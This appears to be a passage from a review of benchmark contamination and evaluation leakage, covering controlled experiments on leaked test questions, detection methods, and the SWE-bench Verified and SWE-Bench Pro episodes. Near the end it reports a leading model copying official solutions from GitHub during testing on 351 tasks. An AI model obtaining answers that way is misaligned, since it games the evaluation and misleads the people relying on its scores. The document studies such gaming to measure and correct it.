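Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained a separate model for every combination of model size and number of copies. The models had between 34 million and 344 million parameters, and each was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation (the "standard budget" below).

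The leaked test was MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, totaling about 1.4 million tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of it into the web text. Each model then wrote solutions by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and a program checked the final answers. The standard version of this program accepted only about 70% of MATH's official solutions, so they first had it repaired.

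With up to ten copies, the scores stayed near those of the clean models, but at about 100 copies they jumped almost to the maximum. A model with 34 million parameters has a standard budget of 680 million tokens, so 100 copies of MATH make up about a fifth of its training text. For the largest model they make up 2%. The 100-copy threshold is therefore unlikely to apply to commercial models, which train on trillions of tokens.

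The gain came entirely from memorisation. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the models on reworded problems with the same numbers, and on problems with the same wording but different numbers. The models solved at most 0.04% of either kind, no better than the clean models. But clean models of this size solve almost no competition problems, so the test can't show whether a model that already knows some mathematics would also do better on reworded problems.

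The gain also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen. At temperature 0, decoding is greedy, meaning the most probable token is always chosen, and at 1, tokens are sampled with the probabilities the model assigns them. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. Raising it from 0 to 1 halved the scores of models that had trained on ten copies or fewer, but cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. Scores fell most on long solutions. With 316 copies, the largest model lost about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

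### Why one copy lowers the loss but not the score

The loss on a solution is the average of −ln(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. Unlike the score, the loss responded to a single copy. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the losses of the clean models,

loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α),

where C is the amount of computation and E is the floor that the loss would approach with unlimited computation. They estimated a floor of 3.594 for clean text. Almost every model that had trained on even one copy was already below it, which they describe as worth more than infinite computation. That conclusion relies on extrapolating from five small models. Larger clean models may learn mathematics that these could not, so 3.594 is probably not a real limit.

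A model's loss on a benchmark question can fall without changing its output. Suppose the correct token at some position has a probability of 1% and a wrong token has 30%. If training on a single copy of the question raises the correct token to 10%, the loss at that position falls by ln(10), or about 2.3, but greedy decoding still picks the wrong token.

A model can fail to recite a long solution even when the correct token usually ranks first, because it can make an error at any position. Suppose a solution has 200 tokens and the model can reach the answer only by reciting it. If the correct token ranks first at 95% of the positions, and errors are independent, the chance of a perfect recitation is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. At 99% it is 13%, and at 99.9% it is 82%. A steady improvement in per-token accuracy therefore produces a sudden jump in the score.

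Schaeffer and colleagues found that, for most models, recitation gets easier further into a solution. They describe the loss at token t as

L_t ≈ B + A · t^(−α),

where A, B and α depend on the model and the number of copies. Adding up the losses gives the probability of reciting T tokens at temperature 1:

P(T) ≈ exp(−B(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)).

If B is 0.01, for example, the first term alone reduces the probability to less than 1% after 500 tokens. If B is close to zero and α is greater than 1, later tokens add so little risk that the probability levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. If B is close to zero and α is at most 1, the probability still falls towards zero, but more slowly. A temperature of τ replaces α with roughly α/τ, so a low temperature can sustain a recitation that would break down at a temperature of 1.

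### Multiple-choice questions and short answers

A model needs to memorise far less for a multiple-choice test, because it only has to make the correct option more probable than a few others. In 2024, Bordt and colleagues trained models on the standard budget, with questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks included in the training text. The table gives the models' accuracy.

| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
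|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
| 774 million | 49% | 65% | 81% | 93% | 96% |
| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

The model with 350 million parameters gained 11 points from four copies and 25 from twelve. Schaeffer and colleagues' largest model was almost the same size and had the same training budget per parameter, yet ten copies of MATH barely raised its score. The answer format probably explains most of this difference, although the benchmarks and model designs also differed.

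Larger models gained more from the same copies of benchmark questions. With 7 billion training tokens, four copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5 points and the largest model's by 20. Training on more text reduced the gain. Twelve copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 18 points when it was trained on twice the standard amount of text, but produced no detectable gain at 15 times the standard amount.

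Wei and colleagues found the same two patterns in their larger models. With 100 billion training tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three benchmarks. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) computed benchmark scores from the results for a contaminated model and its clean twin, each with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens. They repeatedly drew 500 questions, of which 30% had leaked, and combined the contaminated model's answers to the leaked questions with the clean twin's answers to the rest. The table gives the root-mean-square error of the resulting score, in points.

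| Benchmark | Task | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Write a short factual answer | 2.4 | 11.6 | 24.0 |
| MMLU | Pick a lettered answer to an exam question | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| HellaSwag | Pick the likeliest continuation | 0.9 | 5.1 | 5.8 |
| PIQA | Pick the practical solution | 0.9 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| WinoGrande | Fill a gap with one of two nouns | 1.1 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

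Only the leaked 30% of questions can cause an error, so dividing the error by 0.3 gives an upper limit on the average gain on those questions. On PopQA, the limit is 8 points with one copy, 39 with 16 copies and 80 with 64 or more. On MMLU, the limits for the same numbers of copies are 6, 21 and 44 points.

As with copied rows in tables, inflation is largest where the clean model has the most room to improve. Leaking only the hardest MMLU questions, in 64 or 256 copies, inflated the score by 29.2 points, compared with 0.5 points when only the easiest leaked. Results on PopQA also show that requiring models to write an answer doesn't protect a benchmark if the answer is short.

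The models' memorisation was often tied to the exact form of a question. Most WinoGrande questions have a partner with nearly the same wording and the opposite answer. After training on one of the pair, Wei and colleagues' models did worse on the partner than on unseen questions. Some models trained on questions with lettered options and were then tested by having to fill the gap directly. More copies of the questions in the training text lowered these models' accuracy, so contamination can make a model score lower than an otherwise identical model trained without the test questions.

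### Contamination that fades during later training

The effect of leaked questions fades when training continues on new text. In 2024, Bordt and colleagues inserted up to 144 copies of each question early in a small model's training. After one more standard budget of text, the leaked questions still inflated the score, however many copies had been inserted. After five more budgets, the model scored the same on leaked and held-out questions, even with 144 copies. Some of the effect remained when they repeated the same 100 million tokens instead of using new text.

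They then tried this on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, starting from a partly trained version. Adding four copies of each of four benchmarks to the training data raised its accuracy on them by 17 points on average. After another 25,000 training steps, or 13% of the remaining training, 87% of the gain had disappeared. By then, two benchmarks showed no significant inflation, and scores on the other two were still about 2 points too high. A version with 1 billion parameters lost the gain faster, roughly in proportion to its smaller size.

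Models forget leaked questions partly because of weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each later step multiplies what remains of an update by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, 78% of the update would remain after 25,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues found that models forgot faster than this, and also forgot without weight decay, so later updates must overwrite much of what the models learned from the leaked questions.

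In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the contamination experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and seven times the standard training budget. This time, they spread the copies over all of training. Four copies inflated accuracy by about 1 point and 144 copies by 19 points, compared with about 16 and 43 points for a similar model on the standard budget in the 2024 experiment. Some inflation survived because copies kept appearing until the end of training.

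Timing had a similar effect in Wei and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models. Models that trained on the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training had not memorised them by the end, while those that trained on them only in the last quarter memorised more than models with the same copies spread throughout.

In 2024, Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions whose copies appeared, on average, in the middle of training. They suggest that spacing out the copies helps a model remember. Another possible explanation is that they combined questions with different numbers of copies. The average position of 144 randomly placed copies is almost always near the middle, so the most heavily repeated questions may have produced the peak.

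Schaeffer and colleagues used MATH to test the effect of fresh text, extending training to as much as 16 times the standard budget. The loss on the test problems fell for clean models, because the extra text improved them, and rose for heavily contaminated ones, because it diluted the copies of the problems in their training data.

### Test questions in fine-tuning data

Leaks during fine-tuning are followed by less training that could dilute them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned two models on worked answers from a stronger model. The contaminated versions also trained on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with answers from that stronger model. Some of the models then had a short phase of reinforcement learning on other questions, with a program rewarding correct answers.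 The table gives the average share of benchmark questions solved.

| Model | Stage | Clean | Contaminated | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | After fine-tuning | 38.4% | 47.2% | 8.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | After reinforcement learning | 40.5% | 45.6% | 5.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | After fine-tuning | 33.3% | 40.7% | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | After reinforcement learning | 35.4% | 41.7% | 6.3 |

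If these averages cover all the questions and the unseen half gained nothing, the leaked half gained about 18 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama. Wang and colleagues conclude that further training doesn't make the models forget the leak. It did narrow the gap, especially for Qwen. Using the test questions only in the reinforcement learning phase had no consistent effect, lowering Qwen's average by 0.8 points and raising Llama's by 2.2.

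Fine-tuning on legitimate data can also lower a contaminated score. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's separate training problems. This improved the loss on the test problems for models that had trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but worsened it for models that had trained on more. The contaminated models usually got better at new problems while forgetting the memorised solutions, so a drop in test score after fine-tuning may mean the earlier score was inflated.

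Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, compared an accidental leak with deliberate cheating. They used five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, after running three tests to check that each model was not already contaminated. To simulate the accidental leak, they mixed the test questions with 20,000 ordinary examples and trained on the mixture once. To simulate cheating, they trained on the test questions alone three times. Accuracy rose significantly in the vast majority of cases, and the models still correctly answered over 90% of the questions they had got right before.

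Sun and colleagues then changed the test questions in 20 ways, including paraphrasing them, translating them and writing new questions on the same material. They measured how often a model's result on a changed question, right or wrong, stayed the same after contamination with the original. None of the 20 methods did significantly better than the original questions on all five benchmarks. Results that went from right to wrong also count as changed, so this measure doesn't show how much the average score rose.

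Rewording test questions may protect less against contamination in larger models, which can recognise a reworded question. Bordt and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues in which a model with 13 billion parameters gained over 20 points from training on reworded test questions. Wei and colleagues found no such gain in 2025 when they put paraphrased MMLU questions into pretraining. But their models had trained on only 100 billion tokens, and the 8-billion-parameter model trained without the test questions scored 28%, where guessing scores 25%, so it had learned too little of the subject matter to benefit from paraphrases.

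### A model trained mostly on test data

Godey and colleagues built Gaperon, a family of French and English models with up to 24 billion parameters. They filtered the web text for good writing instead of educational content, and the models wrote well but scored below most others of their size on benchmarks. The team then tested the effect of continuing training on a mixture that included the benchmarks' test sets, which in one case made up 75% of the samples.

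The contaminated models reached competitive scores, but even at 75% they beat other open models only moderately, and their writing got somewhat worse. The 75% share doesn't show how many times each question occurred, which the other experiments varied. The comparison is also less strict than one with an otherwise identical model trained without the test data, since the other open models differ in their training text and design. Scores also rose to competitive levels on benchmarks outside the mixture, so some of the gain may have come from practice with typical test questions rather than memorised answers.

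## Estimating inflation in released language models

Developers rarely publish their training data, and retraining a leading model just to leave out a few thousand test questions would be far too expensive. Outsiders therefore usually have to infer the inflation from how the released model answers.

Suppose a share c of the test questions was in the training text, and the model would have answered a share a of all questions correctly without the leak. It now also recalls the answers to a share m of the leaked questions that it would otherwise have got wrong. If the leaked questions are as hard as the rest, its score is

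a + c·m·(1 − a).

With c = 0.3, m = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.62, so the inflation is 12 points. (For copied table rows, m stood for the accuracy on the copies. Here that accuracy is a + m(1 − a), or 0.9.)

An outsider sees only the score of 0.62. The clean accuracy is a = (score − cm)/(1 − cm), which depends on the unknown product cm. It is 0.62 if cm is 0, 0.50 if cm is 0.24, as in the example, and 0.24 if cm is 0.5.

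Knowing c alone is not enough to estimate inflation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a logic test in which 175 of 450 questions shared 13 consecutive words or word pieces with the developers' own training data. Removing those questions changed scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points, depending on the version of the model. *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, also reports scores after removing questions that overlapped with the training data. Most scores changed by no more than 2.5 points, and several rose slightly. Removing a helpful leak can't explain those rises, so they probably reflect chance or a change in the difficulty of the test.

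### Newly written tests

One way to estimate inflation is to write a new test that closely resembles the old one and compare the scores, since the model cannot have trained on questions that had not yet been written. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, and that accuracy fell by up to 13% for some model families. The drop measures inflation only if the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones.

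Recent programming tests show how badly the comparison can fail. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) tested seven models on 100 new tasks written by professional engineers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired benchmark whose tasks come from public code, tested three of the same models.

| Model | Public tasks (Dan and colleagues) | New tasks (Pigott) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
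| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 46.5% | 52.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 63.7% | 33.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 40.0% | 54.9 |

These gaps are not estimates of inflation. Pigott chose the final 100 tasks because current models found them difficult, and the median official solution changes 471 lines of code. The new test also gives partial credit, while the older one counts only complete solutions.

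Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, instead compared benchmark tasks with existing tasks of similar difficulty. They used SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source projects. They paired each of 199 benchmark tasks with another bug fix of similar size from the same project, merged within a year of the benchmark fix. They gave two models the bug reports, without access to the code, and asked which files the fix had changed. A model that remembers the benchmark fixes should do better on the benchmark tasks.

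Some bug reports named the file, so Yang and colleagues removed every pair in which either report did. They also removed one pair in which both reports concerned the same bug, which left 100 pairs.

| Model | Right on benchmark tasks | Right on matched tasks | Gap (95% interval, points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 (−3 to 23) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 (−7 to 21) |

Both intervals include zero. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), found a much larger gap, with up to 76% right on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% on tasks from elsewhere. Differences between projects may explain part of that gap, but the two studies used different models and measures, so the matching may not be the only reason the later study found a smaller one.

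The matched tasks are also public, and a model that had trained on those fixes would show a smaller gap in naming files. But engineers had selected the benchmark tasks for clear descriptions, which could widen the gap. More data would reduce only the noise. Narrowing the interval for GPT-4.1 to 5 points either way would take almost 700 pairs, and the benchmark has 500 tasks. Even an exact gap in naming files would not show how many more bugs the model fixed because of the leak.

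### Reworded questions

Rewording a question takes less work than writing a new one. If a model has memorised the original wording, its accuracy should fall when the words change but the required knowledge stays the same. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models this way on 100 exam questions from MMLU. Average accuracy fell by 5.1 points on paraphrased questions and by 7.0 points on versions that described the main subject instead of naming it.

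On paraphrased questions, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B each lost almost 14 points, while GPT-4o gained 9 and DeepSeek-R1 gained 4, so the averages combine opposite results. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have made them easier for it to answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, where guessing would give 25%, which suggests a fault in how the researchers collected or graded its answers. The results by subject also give an average drop of 11.5 points for the second kind of rewording, not 7.0, and Reddy and Karmakar don't explain the difference.

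Rewording can make a question harder or easier even for a clean model. In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested clean models on original and rewritten questions. Small changes, such as synonyms or typing errors, usually left more than 90% of the results the same. A heavier rewrite of MMLU changed the result on 31% of the questions. In another benchmark, a rewrite turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

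A small drop in score when test questions are reworded doesn't prove that the original score is clean. Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on leaked questions, repeating each three times. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, it scored 97.6% when the test wording matched the training wording and 97.1% when only the meaning matched. A matching clean model scored 28.7% and 24.9%. Comparing only the contaminated model's two scores would suggest an inflation of half a point, when it was about 70 points.

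Rewording is therefore better at raising suspicion than at measuring inflation. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026) reports a test that used nine paraphrases of each question on seven models in many languages. It flagged 67.9% of model-language pairs on PAWS-X, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, and 45.5% on MGSM, a set of translated mathematics problems. These percentages count suspicious cases but don't measure the inflation in each, which could be one point or thirty.

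### Questions from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date of the newest text in its training data. A question published later cannot have leaked, so a model that does better on questions from before its cutoff may have been trained on them. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) made this comparison with forecasting questions, which ask whether an event will happen. Models were more accurate on questions whose outcome was known before their cutoff, by 5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Mini and 26 for Claude Sonnet.

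The older questions may also have been easier to forecast, because events and the people who write questions change over time. A model can learn an outcome from ordinary news reports without seeing the question. That still spoils a test of forecasting, but it means the score gap doesn't show how much the benchmark itself leaked. In other subjects, a model may score higher on older questions because it knows more about their topics, which is a real ability that would also help it answer new questions about those topics.

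*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) refines the use of dates for programming benchmarks. To test whether a model has trained on a project, it gives the model the beginning of a rare piece of code that recurs there. It counts a task as contaminated if the model completes the code exactly and the official fix was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. On three open models with known training data, the method separated contaminated tasks from clean ones with an AUC of about 0.9.

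Removing the contaminated tasks lowered the scores of the ten best submissions by more than 20% of their original values on medium-difficulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified and a similar benchmark. Wu and colleagues conclude that the published scores are greatly overestimated. But the remaining tasks, whose fix came after the cutoff or whose code was later replaced by developers, may be harder, so some of the drop may not be due to inflation.

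The drop also shrank from 40% for 2023 submissions to 5% for 2025 submissions, which Wu and colleagues attribute to better generalisation. Another possibility is that newer models have seen the benchmark itself, which is public and includes every official fix. The "clean" tasks would then have leaked too, and the drop would shrink even though inflation had grown.

### Tests for memorised text

Some contamination tests use the model's own probabilities, which are unusually high for passages it has trained on many times. In 2026, Wei and colleagues tried four such tests on their models with inserted questions. The AUC for telling leaked questions from clean ones was 0.52 to 0.56 for questions inserted once, 0.66 to 0.79 for those inserted 16 times, and at least 0.98 for those inserted 64 or 256 times. The tests miss light contamination, although that usually inflates scores only a little.

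Many companies don't show users these probabilities. Outsiders can instead hide part of a question and ask the model to fill it in. Reddy and Karmakar did this with 513 MMLU questions and counted a question as memorised if the model could supply a missing word. They flagged 72.5% of the questions on average across the six models. They assumed that supplying the word by chance was almost impossible, but a capable reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. Without a comparison on questions the models had never seen, the 72.5% is weak evidence of memorisation.

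They also estimated that leaks had raised accuracy by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the subject area. They multiplied accuracy by the share of questions they had found online and by a fixed factor of 0.4, so they assumed the strength of the effect instead of measuring it. Their estimate also grows with accuracy, although leaks can add less to the score of a model that would answer most questions correctly without them. For science and technology, the formula at the start of this section, with c = 0.181 and m = 0.4, gives an inflation of about 2 points instead of 5.4.

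Different tests can also give very different results. For Flores, a translation benchmark, *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* notes that earlier methods based on matching text had flagged all seven models. The paraphrase test flagged only 1.2% of model-language combinations. Detection can also fail after further training, as Wang and colleagues found in 2025, so a clean result is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

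### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified fell out of use partly because of contamination. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model a bug report and the code before the fix, and the model's solution must pass hidden tests. OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

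OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three reproduced the official fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. Gemini recited one description and its fix when given little more than the task's ID.

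The other reason is that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix with any other name failed.

Neither finding shows how large the inflation is. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recite, so c is unknown. GPT-5 could also see the official fix while it searched for prompts that would make a model recall it, and a model may not recall the same fix when it works on a bug normally. A model that remembers a fix might have found it without that memory. These examples prove exposure, but they don't show how many extra tasks the models solved because of it.

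The flawed tests mostly lower scores, because they fail correct work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) puts the number of flawed tasks found in the audit at about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If only a model that had seen the answers could pass those tasks, and every other task was sound, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so that limit alone doesn't show any inflation. The 59.4% share of audited tasks that were flawed can't be extended to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 often failed. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own evaluations on the benchmark, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

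A model that has seen a task's fix can pass tests that a solver working only from the description would fail. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model mentioned in its reasoning the software version that introduced it. If the model solved all 31 from memory, that added 6.2 points to its score. This is a rough estimate, because the model may have worked out some of the missing details, and the count leaves out any ordinary tasks it solved from memory.

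### What happened to SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement. In OpenAI's tests, contamination was rarer and milder on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model recited a complete official fix. Models scored much lower on it at first, but *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that part of the gap reflects difficulty, since the tasks were longer and harder by design.

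About five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation, after the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review had found 200 broken tasks and human engineers had found 249, which led to an estimate that about 30% were broken. A separate audit of the whole set, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of tasks that were unsolvable as written at 15% to 24%.

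Dan and colleagues published their repaired version in October 2026. They changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. They also cut off internet access, because one leading model had copied official solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of these. Losing those 114 tasks would lower its score on the full set of 731 by about 16 points. This is a rare direct measurement of inflation in a released model, but the inflation comes from answers the model looked up during the test, not from answers in its training text.

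On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks. Much of the rise must come from the repairs, because some of the original tasks rejected correct solutions. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes predate the models, and that blocking the internet can't remove what a model memorised in training. The share of the 99.4% that comes from memory is therefore unknown.

### Correcting a score by spiking

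A developer can estimate inflation better than an outsider by preparing before training. Wei and colleagues propose "spiking", in which the developer picks some test questions at random, inserts a known number of copies of each into the training text, and keeps others out. Because the choice is random, the inserted questions are on average no easier or harder than the rest. The developer can use them to see what a memorised question looks like in this model.

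The developer then computes a memory score for each spiked question, such as one based on the probabilities the model assigns to the question's least likely words. A simple curve converts that score into a probability that the question had leaked. Because the curve has only two parameters, ten spiked questions were enough to fit it well in tests by Wei and colleagues. The developer then uses the curve to estimate the probability that each remaining question leaked by accident.

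A second predictor estimates whether the model would have answered a question correctly without the leak, based on how another language model does on it. This one needs several hundred examples. Wei and colleagues compare four ways of estimating the clean score:

- The naive estimate is the raw score, with no correction.
- Inverse propensity weighting counts each question less the more likely it is to have leaked. A question with a 90% chance of having leaked gets a tenth of the normal weight.
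- Imputation ignores the model's actual answers and averages the predicted chances that a clean model would have been right.
- The combined estimate relies on the actual answer when a question looks clean and on the prediction when it looks leaked. If the model answers correctly, the question has a 90% chance of having leaked and a clean model would have a 40% chance of being right, the question counts as 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.46 of a correct answer.

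They tested these on their simulated MMLU scores, with 30% of the questions leaked. The table gives the typical error in points. In the last two columns, the leaked questions had 64 or 256 copies.

| Estimate | 1 copy | 16 copies | 64 or 256 copies | Only easy questions leaked | Only hard questions leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 | 0.5 | 29.2 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 22.3 |
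| Imputation | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Combined | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 11.2 | 15.4 |

The combined estimate cut the error from 13.1 points to 1.8 when the leaked questions were randomly selected and had many copies. When only easy questions had leaked, every correction made the score less accurate, because the model would have answered most of those questions correctly anyway.

### Why dropping the leaked questions can fail

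The obvious way to correct for leaked questions is to delete them and score the model on the rest. Inverse propensity weighting is a softer version of this. Deletion works if the leaked questions are typical. But suppose 30% of the questions leaked and they were hard, so a clean model would get only 20% of them right. If the clean model would score 50% on the whole test, it must get about 63% of the other questions right. With a recall of 0.8, the contaminated model gets 84% of the leaked questions right and scores about 69% overall. Deleting the leaked questions lowers its score to 63%, which is still 13 points too high because the remaining questions are easier than the full test.

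Even a perfect detector of leaked questions would not prevent this error. Imputation and the combined estimate can reduce it because they keep the hard questions in the test and estimate how a clean model would have done on them. Real detectors also miss some leaked questions, and Chai and colleagues point out that these still inflate the score after the others are removed. Scores on the shortened test also can't be compared with other researchers' scores on the full one.

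Wei and colleagues tested their corrections only on exact copies, in one pair of models with 8 billion parameters. Real leaks also include paraphrases and discussions of a question, which may leave weaker traces. The spiked material can come from outside the benchmark. For PopQA, a test of short factual answers, a memory predictor calibrated on inserted Wikipedia passages cut the error of the heavily contaminated score from 24.0 points to 5.8. A developer could therefore spike a model once and use the result to correct scores on benchmarks it hadn't considered at the time. Outsiders could check those corrections only if the developer released the spiked texts and gave them access to the model's probabilities.

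## Whether preprocessing leakage matters least

The table puts the leaks side by side and separates preprocessing steps that ignore the labels from those that use them.

| Leak | What crosses the split | Usual sign | Typical measured size | What makes it grow | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-free preprocessing | Test features | Either, near zero | −0.007 to +0.001 AUC | Few rows, many features per row | Refit the step in each fold |
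| Feature selection with labels | Test labels | Positive | +0.001 AUC on ordinary tables; +0.02 to +0.29 AUC in small medical datasets | Many features per row, weak real signal | Select inside each fold |
| Target encoding | Test labels | Positive | +0.021 AUC | Few rows per category | Encode inside each fold |
| Choosing a model by held-out score | Held-out scores | Positive | +0.016 AUC for the best of ten seeds; +0.040 AUC for the best of ten configurations | More candidates, fewer test rows | Nested cross-validation or an untouched test set |
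| Copied rows | Whole test rows | Positive | +0.013 to +0.026 AUC with 10% copied | More copies, harder tasks, models that memorise | Remove copies before splitting |
| Oversampling before the split | Copies of rare cases | Positive | +0.07 AUC at 2,000 rows; +0.36 to +0.49 AUC in rebuilt preterm-birth models | Imbalance, small samples | Oversample the training folds only |
| Same person or family on both sides | Related rows | Positive | 27 to 47 accuracy points for brain-scan slices; 0 to +0.04 in r for relatives | More rows per person, fewer people | Keep each person or family in one fold |
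| Training on rows later than the test rows | Information from the future | Positive if patterns change | +0.023 AUC | Faster change over time | Train on earlier rows only |
| Benchmark contamination | Test questions and answers | Usually positive | 1 to 24 accuracy points with 30% of questions leaked | More copies, larger models, copies late in training | Remove matches before training, or write new questions |

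Roth measured most of the AUC figures on ordinary tabular data. The large figures for feature selection and oversampling come from medical studies with few patients. Yagis and colleagues measured the brain-slice figures, Rosenblatt and colleagues the figure for relatives, and Wei and colleagues the language-model figures.

AUC, accuracy and correlation do not convert into one another. If a model memorises copies of 10% of its test rows, its accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.82, but an AUC of 0.80 can rise to 0.84. Even within one unit, equal increases are not always equivalent, since raising r from 0.80 to 0.84 adds almost 7 percentage points to the share of variance explained, whereas raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 adds a quarter of a point. The table therefore supports a rough ordering within each unit and only a loose one across units.

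### Roth's case against the textbooks

Roth concludes that textbooks warn most about scaling before the split, which matters least, and too little about choosing models by test score, which matters most. On the summary page *Which leakage types actually matter?* (2026), Roth writes, "Textbooks emphasize the leakage class that barely matters on average." This conclusion holds only if label-free preprocessing leakage is near zero, the other leaks are much larger, and the tested datasets resemble those used in practice.

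The argument also depends on Roth's claim that every machine-learning textbook tells readers to normalise inside the fold, but Roth reports no survey of textbooks. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* does nearly the opposite. It allows label-free screening before cross-validation, and its cautionary example is feature selection that uses labels.

### Label-free steps

There is good evidence that scaling leaks almost nothing. Roth found this, as did Sharma on ordinary tabular data and Demircioğlu on medical scan data with more features than patients.

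The main objection, from Moscovich and Rosset, is that label-free steps can bias a score in either direction and that no upper limit on the bias holds for every possible step. In ordinary steps, though, the bias disappears as rows are added, and nobody has measured a large bias from scaling on real data. These points don't cover every label-free step. Principal component analysis made random forests look better in Hornung and colleagues' biomedical data with very many columns, and nobody has measured the effect of merging rare categories on real data.

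Findings also conflict on correcting for the scanning site. Rosenblatt and colleagues found almost no effect when they did it on all participants, but the review *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* (2026) cites work in which harmonising images before the split inflated scores. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that the difference could depend on how participants are distributed across sites. They would expect a large leak if one site scanned all the patients and another all the healthy controls, because the site would then reveal the label and correcting for it would use label information, even though the step appears not to.

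Preprocessing leakage can also change how two models compare, even when its average effect on scores is near zero. *Benchmarking supervised classifiers within a design-of-experiments framework* (Sabatini, 2026) trained two classifiers to identify which of the three parts of Dante's *Divine Comedy* a canto belongs to. It trained each one with a vocabulary selected from all 100 cantos and again with a vocabulary selected from the training cantos alone. Over 100 random splits, the leak barely changed the scores of a regularised regression but lowered those of a support vector machine.

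Sabatini says that this altered the ranking of the two classifiers, but the published tests don't show a reversal. The difference between the classifiers was significant with and without the leak, though the leak reduced its effect size for accuracy from 0.45 to 0.39. A reduction like this could matter if two models were nearly tied.

### How much larger the other leaks are

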